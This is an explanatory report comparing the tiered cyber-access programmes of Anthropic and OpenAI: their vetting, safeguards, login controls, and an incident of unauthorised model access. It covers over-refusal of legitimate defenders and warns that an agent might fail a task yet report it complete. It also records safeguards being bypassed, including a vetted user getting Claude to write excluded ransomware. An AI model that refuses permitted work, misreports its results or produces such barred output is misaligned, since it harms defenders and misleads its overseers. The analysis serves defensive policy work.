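| Anthropic, no approval | Reviewing code, finding flaws in one's own source code, patching known flaws, triaging alerts | Standard safeguards |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, triaging and confirming vulnerabilities | Adds Mythos models; cyber safeguards relaxed for defensive work |
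| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, adversary emulation, developing exploits and other offensive tools | Same models; cyber safeguards relaxed for offensive testing |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Same models; fewest restrictions |
| OpenAI, Standard | Secure code review and patching, threat modelling, general defensive work | Standard safeguards |
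| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Triaging vulnerabilities, code review, malware analysis, detection engineering, incident response, checking patches | Fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Fewer refusals on more general models; adds cyber models trained to refuse less |

All three of Anthropic's tiers include the same models, so a higher tier permits more work but doesn't provide a stronger model. Anthropic says the programme offers "reduced blocking classifiers", which suggests that it mainly adjusts the filters outside the model. Anthropic also warns approved users that classifiers may still block work their tier allows, and that the model may refuse it. Safeguards in other fields, such as biology, stay the same at every tier.

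OpenAI's Blue tier works on the outside filters alone, while Red adds models with different trained refusals.

At every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unusable), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. A team with Specialized Access may therefore test whether an attacker could break into a power grid's controls, but may not use Claude to damage the grid.

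This list is much shorter than the prohibited group in the Fable 5 rules, though Anthropic presents it as incomplete. It omits malware development and hiding from security software. Red Team Access covers adversary emulation and offensive tools, which often involve both, so Anthropic seems to let vetted testers do some of what it prohibits for the public.

OpenAI forbids Daybreak users to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. It also forbids dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised. In May, OpenAI said that safeguards on the vetted version of GPT-5.5 would still block credential theft, stealth, persistence (keeping hold of a machine after breaking in), malware deployment and exploiting other people's systems.

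A filter can look for signs of ransomware or extortion in a conversation, but it can't check whether the user has a signed contract authorising the work. A rule based on authorisation therefore relies much more on the user's honesty and on later investigation.

### Newer models need higher approval

Blue approval covers a smaller share of OpenAI's range than it used to. In August, OpenAI recommended that most defenders use it to get fewer blocks with GPT-5.6 Sol. By late November, access worked as follows.

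| Model | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval for this model |

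Blue users can still use GPT-6.2 Astra, but with the same safeguards as any other customer. OpenAI had promised Blue users access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities, but gave it only to those who worked in an organisation with Red approval.

OpenAI doesn't explain these rules. The most likely reason for them is that it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, since relaxing the same safeguards is riskier on a model that can break into hardened systems. But individuals can't normally apply for Red. An independent researcher can get a Mythos model with relaxed safeguards from Anthropic for malware analysis, while OpenAI relaxes safeguards for the same person only on its older or less capable models.

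### One task at several levels

Suppose a company has repaired the React flaw that OpenAI used in its May comparison and wants an exploit to check the repair on its own test server. An ordinary user of GPT-5.5 might not get one, because the filter could block it or the model could refuse. With vetted access, the same model wrote the exploit, documented how to fix the flaw, and offered to build a repaired version for comparison.

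The company might next want to try the exploit on a live system. OpenAI's prompt for this step gave an internet address but no evidence of who owned it. The vetted version of GPT-5.5 suggested checking software versions and planning a test without the exploit, while only GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack tool.

Both models received the same prompt, so the results differed because the accounts had access to different models. OpenAI had checked the user when it approved the account, but that approval could not establish that the user had permission to test every address they might enter later. If an approved tester had entered the address of a stranger's system, the prompt would have been much the same.

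In August OpenAI also asked GPT-5.6 Sol for the Mac program that decrypts Chrome's cookies. The model declined in almost the same words whether the outside filters were on or off. Blue access would have helped the company with an exploit for its test server, but it made no difference to this request.

### The completion-rate test

OpenAI measured this effect more widely in its August test of advanced requests, which it calls the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. Completion rates were 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.0% for Sol with Blue access, 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

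Blue barely changed the figure because it left Sol's trained refusals in place. The filters may well catch many of the same requests, but removing the filters helps only with requests that the model does not refuse, such as the React exploit.

The test also measures willingness more than skill. OpenAI defined the rate as how often models "will respond" to the requests, and Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) describes it as how often each model agrees to handle them. The definition doesn't require the exploit to work. OpenAI did not publish the number of requests with the results, so outsiders can't judge how precise the percentages are.

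A low score isn't necessarily bad, because OpenAI wants its general model to refuse most of these requests from the public.

OpenAI also tested the quality of the models' work. In one test, it gave models the current version of an open-source program and asked for the most damaging working exploit they could produce, along with a technical report. It graded the severity of their findings and how accurately they judged that severity. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on this test but lost to it on two others. The Next Web concluded that the specialist model was better at the narrow offensive task but not consistently better at the rest of the job. For many teams with Red access, Sol may still be the better choice when it does not refuse the task.

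### How often models refuse legitimate defenders

The best measurements of how often models wrongly refuse defensive work come from older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the prompts came from authorised defence, so in principle the models should have helped every time.

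The models refused 12.2% of requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, 6.6%. The rate also varied by task. It was 43.8% for system hardening, 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response. The models refused no requests to analyse logs, which seldom use attack terms.

Models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of prompts without them. But Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals better from a prompt's overall meaning than from its attack vocabulary and claims of permission. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the two predictions scored 0.827 and 0.572 respectively. A defender who avoided the word "exploit" might therefore still have been refused, because the request as a whole resembled an attack.

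Telling the model that the work was authorised seemed to make it refuse more often. It refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition or the user's defensive role, and 11.6% of the rest. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when asking for something sensitive, which could explain part of the gap. But when the researchers rewrote the refused prompts without the claim of permission, the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

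Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often pretend to be security researchers. That association is reasonable, and is another reason to grant permission to vetted accounts instead of relying on what a prompt claims.

The percentages are outdated because all three models are from 2024. The study also used text patterns to identify refusals and counted vague, generic advice as a refusal. It covered single exchanges in a student competition, while professionals now often give an agent a long task.

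More recent reports suggest that the problem persists, but they don't give comparable rates. OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledged that this could hinder harmless users. Anthropic added a stricter classifier to Fable 5 before bringing the model back, and said the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

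Anthropic's billing rules also imply that its cyber classifiers block harmless work more often than its classifiers for biology, model copying and AI development do. Anthropic charges for some requests that the classifiers in those three fields block before an answer begins, and explains that its false-alarm rates are lowest there. It doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked at the same stage.

In July, Anthropic put taking malware apart in the benign group, which its classifiers were not supposed to block. In October, it warned that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on generally available models, and advised affected professionals to apply to the Cyber Verification Program. People may therefore need Anthropic's approval to do work it considers benign without interruption.

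Defenders bear these burdens even though determined attackers can still get through. AISI found ways around GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of pre-launch testing. The safeguards may still be worth having, because they slow attackers down and stop those with less skill or patience. But blocking more requests from everyone places a heavy burden on defenders for the protection it adds, and relaxing the rules for people the company has checked is a sensible way to reduce that burden.

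Wrong refusals could do more damage when an agent is working alone. A person can rephrase a blocked question or do the job by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might fail to secure a machine and still report the task as complete. Anthropic's apps reduce this risk by switching to a weaker model and telling the user. Developers using its API have to set up the switch themselves. Until they do, Anthropic answers a blocked request with status code 200, the web's usual signal for success, and gives the reason for stopping in a separate field. An agent that checks only the status code could mistake the refusal for a finished job.

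## Checking who applicants are and what they do

Relaxed safeguards help defenders only if the AI company can keep most attackers from getting them too. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers relaxed safeguards to "qualifying security professionals", who must prove who they are and what they have done before, and also make certain promises. Anthropic also needs to know what they will do with the model, which is much harder to establish.

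### Identity and business checks

An applicant to Anthropic's programme first chooses whether to apply as an individual or an organisation. Individuals, such as independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters (people who look for flaws in companies' systems for rewards), can apply only for Defense Access, the lowest tier. An organisation submits a single application through an owner or administrator of its account. Approval covers only the account used to apply. Van de Meer (2026) points out in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* that a researcher approved on a private account can't rely on that approval in an employer's account.

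Applicants then verify their identity through Persona, a company that checks identities for both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs an original government photo ID, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Photocopies, digital IDs and employee badges aren't accepted. An organisation gives its legal name, address and business registration number, and the person applying on its behalf shows photo ID. Persona holds the images. Anthropic can view the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't keep copies.

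These checks attach a real name to an account, which should put off casual criminals and make it harder for someone Anthropic has banned to return under a new name. But professional criminals and intelligence officers can have valid passports. Registering a company is cheap and quick in many countries, so a registration number is evidence of little more than the company's existence.

Anthropic asks for the ID of the person who files an organisation's application. An administrator can then add colleagues without applying again. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users, all from the team named in the application. Anthropic therefore relies on the employer to know who most of these people are.

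### Describing the work and proving competence

The applicant next describes their security work and how they will use Claude. Anyone can write a plausible description, but the description also limits what they may do later. In one approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which its recipient published, Anthropic relaxed its safeguards only for the uses the applicant had described and reserved the right to narrow or revoke the approval if the account was used for anything else.

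Defense Access requires little more than this. Anthropic asks for identity or business verification, the description, a statement about security controls and acceptance of the terms, but no certificate or proof of past work. Van de Meer, who applied in September under the older programme, also had to supply evidence that others could check, and offered a long-running security blog and public profiles. But the older approval unblocked basic penetration testing, which now requires Red Team Access. Anthropic seems to have moved the evidence requirement to that tier, where the work is riskier.

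For Red Team Access, the evidence depends on the kind of applicant. An in-house red team has to show that its employer runs a real security programme. Anthropic accepts any of these:

- the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report
- a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which confirms that an organisation manages information security according to an international standard
- a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor assesses whether security controls worked over a period of time
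- a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least 12 months

Operators of critical infrastructure can instead cite a security obligation that applies to their sector, and must also supply their listing in a sector registry. Every in-house team gives its name, leader and approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide one proof of skill, which can be a staff member's certificate in offensive security, published research or conference talks, or a redacted test report.

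A government red team gives the same details, confirmation and proof of skill, but doesn't have to prove that its employer has a security programme.

An established testing firm needs only one credential in its own name. This can be authorisation to assign entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, or a recent credit there for finding a flaw. Full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, also counts, as does a testing accreditation such as CREST or the British government's CHECK scheme.

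A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

The requirements for firms are uneven. One recent CVE credit, which a firm might earn by reporting a minor flaw, could spare it from providing any of the four items. Anthropic warns that fitting a description doesn't guarantee approval, so its reviewers may well look harder at a firm with a single credit. The one-year rule is a sensible obstacle to someone who sets up a company just to apply, but they could still wait or buy an older company.

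A testing firm needs further approval before it can use its access for clients, because membership covers only work on the firm's own systems and independent bug hunting. The firm has to apply separately for each service it sells, explain who operates the model and what clients receive, and name a company officer who takes responsibility. Anthropic can expel a firm that serves clients without this approval.

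Anthropic works with the US government to vet applicants for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they have permission to test systems such as power grids, and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access.

### What reviewers can check

Anthropic prefers evidence that its reviewers can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public registry or a certificate on the issuer's own site. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence must match the applicant's. For some requirements, though, Anthropic relies solely on what the applicant says.

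| Evidence | How Anthropic can confirm it | What it shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and selfie | Persona's check | A real person with that name applied | Skill and intent |
| Business registration | Official register | The company exists | Whether it does honest security work |
| Offensive security certificate | Issuer's directory | The holder passed a test of skill | How the holder will use the skill |
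| CVE credit | Public catalogue | The firm found a flaw and got credit for it | How skilled or trustworthy the rest of the firm is |
| ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 report | The issuer, or the full dated document | The organisation has audited security controls | Whether its red team is competent |
| Redacted test report | Mostly by judging whether it looks genuine | The team has probably done this work | Whether the hidden details are true |
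| Promise to get permission for every test | Applicant's word | The applicant knows the rule | Whether the owner of a future target will agree |
| Staff background checks | Applicant's word | The organisation accepts responsibility for them | Whether it carried them out, and how well |

None of this evidence establishes an applicant's intent. A record of reporting flaws responsibly probably comes closest, because it shows how the applicant behaved when they knew of flaws an attacker could exploit. But an applicant with a good record could still misuse the model, and a well-intentioned newcomer may have no record.

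As the React example showed, approving an account doesn't establish that the user has permission for each later test. When Anthropic reviews an application, it can ask the applicant to promise to get permission, but it can't check permissions that don't exist yet.

Organisations must attest to more security controls at each tier. For Defense Access, an organisation must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and replaces its API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December, it will need phishing-resistant authentication and will no longer be able to use long-lived keys. Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and protection against malware.

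Anthropic can enforce a few of these requirements itself. For example, its developer console does not activate Defense Access for a group of users whose keys last longer than seven days. But Anthropic has no comparable way to see whether an employer checked a new tester's criminal record.

### Decisions and second attempts

Applicants cannot edit or cancel an application after accepting the terms. Anthropic aims to decide within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, although Red Team reviews currently take longer because of high demand. It has no target time for Specialized Access. Reviewing a service or product for customers takes about a week. If someone applies for a higher tier and qualifies for a lower one, Anthropic gives them the lower tier while it reviews the rest of the application.

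Target times for deciding applications have changed several times. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* promised a decision within two business days, and in October the company was aiming for seven. With separate targets for each tier, an applicant for defensive work need not wait behind a red team whose certificates need checking.

An unsuccessful applicant can try again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. Better evidence won't fix every refusal, because an honest company could still fail on any of several factors that Anthropic listed in October. These include the laws where it operates, the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

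### OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI publishes precise conditions for individuals' accounts but says much less about what makes an applicant trustworthy. An individual must be at least 18, live in a supported region and have an eligible paid plan. They must also turn on OpenAI's stronger login settings and set up a physical security key before the identity check. Existing users had until 1 October to do this. Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue, though a few have Red access as exceptions.

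According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation fills in a form, and Persona then contacts it for a "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI next checks the organisation's eligibility and suitability itself, and decides whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both.

OpenAI says it may ask applicants about their organisation and its security skills, the work they want to do, the account they will use, and "verification or trust information". It weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* gave the same lists in June, so the published criteria did not become more specific as OpenAI added more powerful models.

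An applicant can't tell from these criteria which certificates count, how long a company must have existed, or what proof of permission a red team needs. OpenAI gives no target time for a decision either. It does say that buying its services doesn't guarantee approval.

The ecosystem criterion concerns how much good an applicant could do, not whether they are honest. It would presumably favour someone who maintains a widely used program over an equally trustworthy consultant with three small clients. That is a reasonable way to allocate scarce access, but a consultant who is refused might wrongly conclude that OpenAI considers them a risk.

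Anthropic's detailed list of criteria seems better overall than a vague one, because honest applicants can see what they are missing. Attackers can also learn from it what to prepare, but the list reduces this risk by favouring evidence in records that the applicant doesn't control. Faking an entry in a certification body's directory is much harder than writing a convincing description of one's job.

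### What applicants report

Several people have described quick approvals from Anthropic. AppSec Santa, a one-person security research practice, applied to the older programme in May after Claude Code refused to help analyse a worm (malware that spreads itself) that was stealing developers' credentials. The researcher applied at noon and Anthropic approved the application by 3:27 pm. Claude then answered essentially the same question. The researcher had cited a published article on the worm, so the reviewers had relevant work to look at, but three and a half hours left little time to investigate.

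Many of the complaints about OpenAI concern its identity check. In August, OpenAI apologised for removing some individuals' Daybreak Blue access after it corrected a technical fault in its verification process. It told them to reapply but did not guarantee approval. One of them wrote in the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that they had held access for more than a month, reapplied and were told that the account was ineligible or the identity could not be verified. Support staff could not restore the earlier result or change the new one.

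OpenAI called the fault "our error", but its apology doesn't make clear whether the fault let in people who should have failed or shut out people who should have passed. The two mistakes have very different consequences for security.

Another user had held access since April, but their work email account couldn't use the new login settings. On OpenAI's advice, the user opened a personal account and completed Persona's steps, but was refused, according to the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*. A second person in that thread saved a record of the data exchanged with OpenAI's servers. It listed the account as eligible before and after the check, but the verification as failed. That person acknowledged that finishing Persona's form doesn't prove that Persona approved the result.

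The same applicant can also get different answers from the two companies. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user reports that Anthropic approved them instantly while OpenAI repeatedly refused them. Sometimes the problem may just be the applicant's device. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, who describes himself as a certified bug bounty hunter, couldn't get past the ID check. Another user replied that it had worked on an Apple device after problems on Windows and Android.

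These accounts show that applicants can fail for reasons they can't discover, but not how common such failures are. People are more likely to post about a refusal than an approval, and nobody has confirmed the posters' identities. In August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals. It now allows another attempt in some cases, but its support staff still can't explain or override a decision.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published an approval rate or an error rate for its vetting. Anthropic said in July that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly", and offered an appeal form. It could estimate wrongful refusals from successful appeals. Wrongful approvals are harder to count, because a company discovers them only when it catches someone, but it could estimate how often they happen by paying testers to apply under false pretences and counting how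 many get through.

### An invented example of vetting errors

The numbers in this example are invented, because the real ones are unknown. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1% of them are malicious. Basic vetting approves 95% of honest applicants and 5% of malicious ones. A stricter process approves 80% of honest applicants and 1% of malicious ones.

| Result | Basic vetting | Stricter vetting |
|---|---|---|
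| Honest applicants approved | 9,405 | 7,920 |
| Honest applicants rejected | 495 | 1,980 |
| Malicious applicants approved | 5 | 1 |
| Malicious applicants rejected | 95 | 99 |

Under basic vetting, about one approved user in 1,900 is malicious. But 84% of rejected applicants are honest, because honest applicants far outnumber malicious ones. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone is an attacker, so a company has good reason to explain its refusals and let people reapply.

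The stricter process keeps out four more attackers and 1,485 more defenders, or about 370 defenders for each attacker. That could be worth it for a tier that permits attacks on a power grid's controls, where one malicious user could do enormous damage, but it would be hard to justify for a tier meant for reading logs and analysing malware. So Anthropic's decision to ask for little at Defense Access and much more at higher tiers makes sense.

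Attackers also have more to gain from higher tiers, so a larger share of the applicants there may be malicious. If 5% of the 10,000 were malicious, basic vetting would let in 25 attackers instead of five.

If everyone who failed basic vetting applied once more with the same odds, the company would approve another 470 defenders and about five more attackers. Nearly every defender would then have access, but the number of attackers with access would have roughly doubled. An attacker with a 5% chance each time would be more likely than not to get in by the 14th attempt, which would take about three months with a seven-day wait between attempts.

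Real attempts aren't independent like this. Someone without a required certificate will keep failing until they get one, and a reviewer who can see earlier applications may become suspicious. The identity check can't detect intent, but it helps the company recognise that the same person is applying again.

### The comparison with bank checks

Banks also have to accept many customers without knowing what each one intends. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a security practitioner's blog post, divides their "know your customer" checks into three parts. A bank verifies a customer's identity before opening an account. It then works out what activity to expect from that customer, so that unusual activity stands out. It reviews higher-risk customers more closely and continues to monitor them.

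The AI programmes have a version of each part. Persona checks applicants' identities, the description of the work gives the company an idea of what to expect, and riskier tiers require more evidence. If a firm that applied to test its own web application starts probing a hospital's network, Anthropic can investigate, even though the firm's documents were all genuine. Continuing review can also catch an honest applicant who later turns to crime, or a thief using a stolen account.

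An AI company may have less information for judging a request than a bank has for judging a payment. A payment has an amount and a recipient, and a bank can compare both with the customer's history. A request to test an internet address doesn't show whether the address's owner agreed to the test. A bank can also sometimes hold a suspicious payment. A user who has received a working exploit keeps it even if the company then closes the account.

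The blog post also gives a reason to doubt how well the early checks worked. Anthropic approved its author in April, a few days after they applied, and the author thought the process "wasn't exactly robust". The approval explicitly excluded ransomware, but the author then got Claude Opus 4.7 to write some. This was one person's test of an older model and the older programme. Approving the author may have been the right decision, since they were apparently a genuine professional, but the filters failed to enforce the limits of the approval.

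## Controlling use after an organisation is approved

A bank with Red Team Access may have tens of thousands of employees, but only a few dozen who test its defences. It also has contractors, software that calls the model automatically, and perhaps a customer-service chatbot built on the same model. The AI company has vetted the bank and the person who applied, but not most of the people and programs that could send requests from the bank's accounts. The bank and the AI company therefore need further controls over which people and programs get the relaxed safeguards.

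### Separating security work from everything else

On most of Anthropic's business products, an administrator must switch access on after the organisation is approved. In Claude Console, where developers manage software that uses the model, the administrator assigns the programme to a workspace, a separate area with its own members and credentials. In Claude Enterprise, the version for large organisations, the administrator assigns it to a role and chooses which groups have that role. Anthropic advises organisations to give each tier its own workspace, role or cloud account, and to reserve Specialized Access for the few people whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access. It also advises them not to give any tier to employees who do no security work.

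This separation limits what an attacker gains by taking over an account. Someone who steals an accountant's login gets only the ordinary model, because the accountant isn't in the security team's workspace. The separation also protects against misuse of the bank's own products. If its chatbot ran in the approved workspace, any visitor to the bank's website could send requests to a model with relaxed safeguards. Anthropic doesn't allow the programme in an organisation's default workspace, presumably because software not assigned to another workspace tends to end up there.

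Customers on Anthropic's Team plan, which is meant for smaller groups, can't choose which users get access. It turns on automatically for every user, so an attacker who takes over any account gets the relaxed safeguards. Anthropic offers these customers only Defense Access, which limits the harm such an attacker could do.

OpenAI also leaves Daybreak off by default. For staff who use ChatGPT or Codex, the workspace owner turns it on for chosen roles. Codex users then have to switch it on themselves before making a request. For software that uses the API, the owner of the API organisation has to enable Daybreak for a particular project, and a project owner can't do so, according to OpenAI. The software can then select a Daybreak tier in each request. With earlier models, software that didn't specify a tier got the highest one available, but from GPT-6.1 Terra onwards it gets the standard safeguards,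 OpenAI says.

The user's switch won't stop an attacker who has taken over an approved account, since the attacker can turn it on. The switch mainly prevents accidents, such as an agent doing routine programming with fewer safeguards than it needs. The administrator's settings provide more protection, unless the attacker has taken over an administrator's account.

### Seat limits

Anthropic allows up to 75 approved users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access, with no default limit for Defense Access. A limit reduces the number of accounts an attacker could steal and makes it harder for a red team to share its access with the rest of the company.

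Every administrator of the organisation takes up a seat, even if they never test anything. Anthropic doesn't explain this rule, but an administrator can add people to a workspace, so an attacker with an administrator's account could probably get the same access as a tester.

A company with 60 testers and 15 administrators, and nobody in both groups, would fill all 75 seats allowed. If the IT department then appointed a sixteenth administrator to cover someone's holiday, every workspace would lose its access under the programme until the company removed one tester or one administrator. An appointment unrelated to security could therefore interrupt the whole red team in the middle of a test.

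With Specialized Access, the same 16 administrators would leave only nine seats for testers. This gives companies a reason to appoint fewer administrators, which is sensible anyway because attackers value those accounts. But Anthropic could enforce the limit with less disruption by blocking only the 76th user.

### Protecting people's logins

In a phishing attack, the attacker sends someone to a fake login page, collects their password and any one-time code, and quickly enters both on the real site. Phishing-resistant sign-in replaces the password with a passkey, a secret stored on a device. The device uses the secret to sign a message from the website. The browser allows this only at the site's real address, so a fake page gets nothing that works on the real site.

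OpenAI has tightened this requirement for individuals. On 1 June, it made its stronger login settings, called Advanced Account Security, compulsory for individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models. At that time, these settings allowed passkeys stored in software. OpenAI now requires every individual with Daybreak access to have at least one physical security key. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the passkey standard, says no phishing email can steal such a key.

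Many software passkeys are copied between a person's devices through an online account, so someone who takes over that account may be able to get the passkey too. A qualifying physical key protects against this because its secret can't be copied to another device, so the attacker needs the key itself. OpenAI checks the key's model during registration and currently rejects two models made by TrustKey.

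An attacker who could reset a login by email could bypass these protections, so OpenAI disables passwords, email and text-message codes, and ordinary email recovery on these accounts. A user who can no longer sign in must enter a recovery key saved earlier and then wait 48 hours, which presumably gives the real owner time to notice a theft. A user who loses every sign-in method and every recovery key may lose the account permanently, because support staff can't restore it.

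Organisations with Daybreak Red must use single sign-on, so staff log in through their employer's central system. When a tester leaves, the employer can end their access to Daybreak by closing their central account. Without single sign-on, a former employee might keep a working login because nobody remembered to cancel it.

Physical keys also cost money to manage. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* notes the work of sending keys to staff and replacing lost ones, and warns that keys can be awkward in emergencies and in automated software pipelines. A program can't tap a physical key, so it needs another way to prove its identity.

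### Protecting software credentials

An API key works for anyone who has a copy, and developers sometimes publish these keys by mistake along with their code. A key that never expires can remain useful to a thief for years.

Until 15 December, Anthropic lets software use Defense Access with API keys that expire within seven days. If a thief is equally likely to copy a seven-day key at any point in its life, the key will work for another three and a half days on average. That is much better than a permanent key, but it is still a long time to have access to a model that can finish difficult security work in under a day.

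Defense Access will stop accepting API keys on 15 December, when phishing-resistant sign-in also becomes compulsory at this tier. Customers with older scripts that use these keys have to change them before then. Red Team and Specialized workspaces must already have API keys turned off. Anthropic recommends moving to Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the system it runs on and gets a temporary credential. Developers then have no permanent key to leak, although an attacker who controls the program or its cloud account could still obtain new credentials.

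OpenAI still uses API keys for Daybreak but ties each key to one project, so a key stolen from a project without Daybreak doesn't provide Daybreak access.

OpenAI also requires an address allowlist by default for GPT-6 Cyber, so API requests must come from internet addresses the customer has registered. This prevents someone who steals an API key from using it on their own computer. The allowlist offers much less protection against an intruder inside the customer's network, whose requests may come from an approved address.

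### Using the models for customers

Both companies require a security firm to get further permission before using its access for customers, and the permission it can get depends largely on who controls the model.

| Arrangement | Who directs the model | What the customer receives | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, managed service | The firm's staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | Firms can apply |
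| Anthropic, constrained product | The firm's product; customers can't direct the model | Results for defensive work, without the model's raw output | Firms can apply, for Defense Access with data retention |
| Anthropic, unconstrained product | Often the customer, for example through a chat window | Possibly the model's raw output | Not yet available |
| OpenAI, managed service | The partner's trained staff | The outcome of the work | Partner programme |
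| OpenAI, product integration | The partner's product, within set limits | Selected results | Partner programme |

Letting a security firm's customers prompt the model would weaken vetting because Anthropic has checked the firm but not its customers. A criminal whom Anthropic had rejected could subscribe to the firm's product and use it to request an exploit. The firm could vet its customers, but it would lose a sale each time it turned someone away. Anthropic would also have to trust every such firm to vet people as carefully as Anthropic does.

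Customers who can't prompt a model directly can still misuse a product built on it. They could give a code-scanning product someone else's program and receive a list of its flaws, but they couldn't then ask the model to write an exploit or explain how to use it on a live system. A managed service is safer still if the firm's staff check who owns the system before starting work.

Customers of some third-party platforms built on Claude can also apply to Anthropic for Defense or Red Team Access and link their platform accounts. This avoids the main problem with an unconstrained product, because Anthropic vets the organisation whose staff will prompt the model. However, each customer has to go through vetting, which takes much longer than buying a subscription.

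OpenAI forbids Daybreak users to extend their access to customers or other outsiders, and directs firms that want to serve customers to its partner programme. The ban also covers using Daybreak in security services that a firm sells. A penetration-testing company with Daybreak Red could therefore break OpenAI's rules by using Daybreak to test a client's system, even with the client's full permission, if OpenAI had not also permitted the commercial use.

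ITPro reported that OpenAI started the partner programme in June with GPT-5.5. OpenAI works with partners on safeguards while they build and test their services, so it can examine the product as well as the company selling it.

In Claude Console, a firm can use one workspace for approved internal work and another, with ordinary safeguards, for customers. A firm on a Team plan can't divide its account this way, so Anthropic tells it not to serve customers from that account until the service has approval.

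### Unapproved use of Mythos Preview

In April, people outside Project Glasswing got access to Mythos Preview through a company that worked for Anthropic. They belonged to a private online forum and gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They reportedly used the credentials of a forum member who worked for an Anthropic evaluation contractor. Bloomberg reported the access on 21 April, two weeks after the announcement, based on evidence that included screenshots and a live demonstration.

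Fortune (2026) reported that information from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, also helped the group. Tom's Hardware traces the Mercor breach to an earlier one at the company LiteLLM, and argues that Anthropic's security was no better than that of its least secure supplier.

The group had used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks, according to Bloomberg's source, and still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the supplier or affected its own systems.

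According to VKTR, in late April Anthropic still had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut off their access, or whether they had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation or any changes it made in response. It introduced stricter account rules in October but didn't mention the incident in the published rules.

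The group got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so better vetting of customers would not have prevented this. Phishing-resistant sign-in stops a stranger from tricking someone into giving up their login, but it might not have helped here, because a contractor who wants to share access can sign in with a physical key and let friends use the session. An address allowlist or a rule requiring company-controlled devices could have made this harder, depending on how the contractor's systems worked.

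There is no public evidence that the group did any harm, but Anthropic's restriction on the model failed on its first day. Anthropic's rules for contractors who test its models before or during a restricted release need to be as strict as its rules for customers.

### Losing access

An AI company can cut off an approved user after misuse, but users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. On 12 June, Anthropic disabled some access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government export control directive, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026).

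The order ended access for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. But some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). A defender that depends on a restricted model therefore needs another way to carry on urgent work if access suddenly ends.

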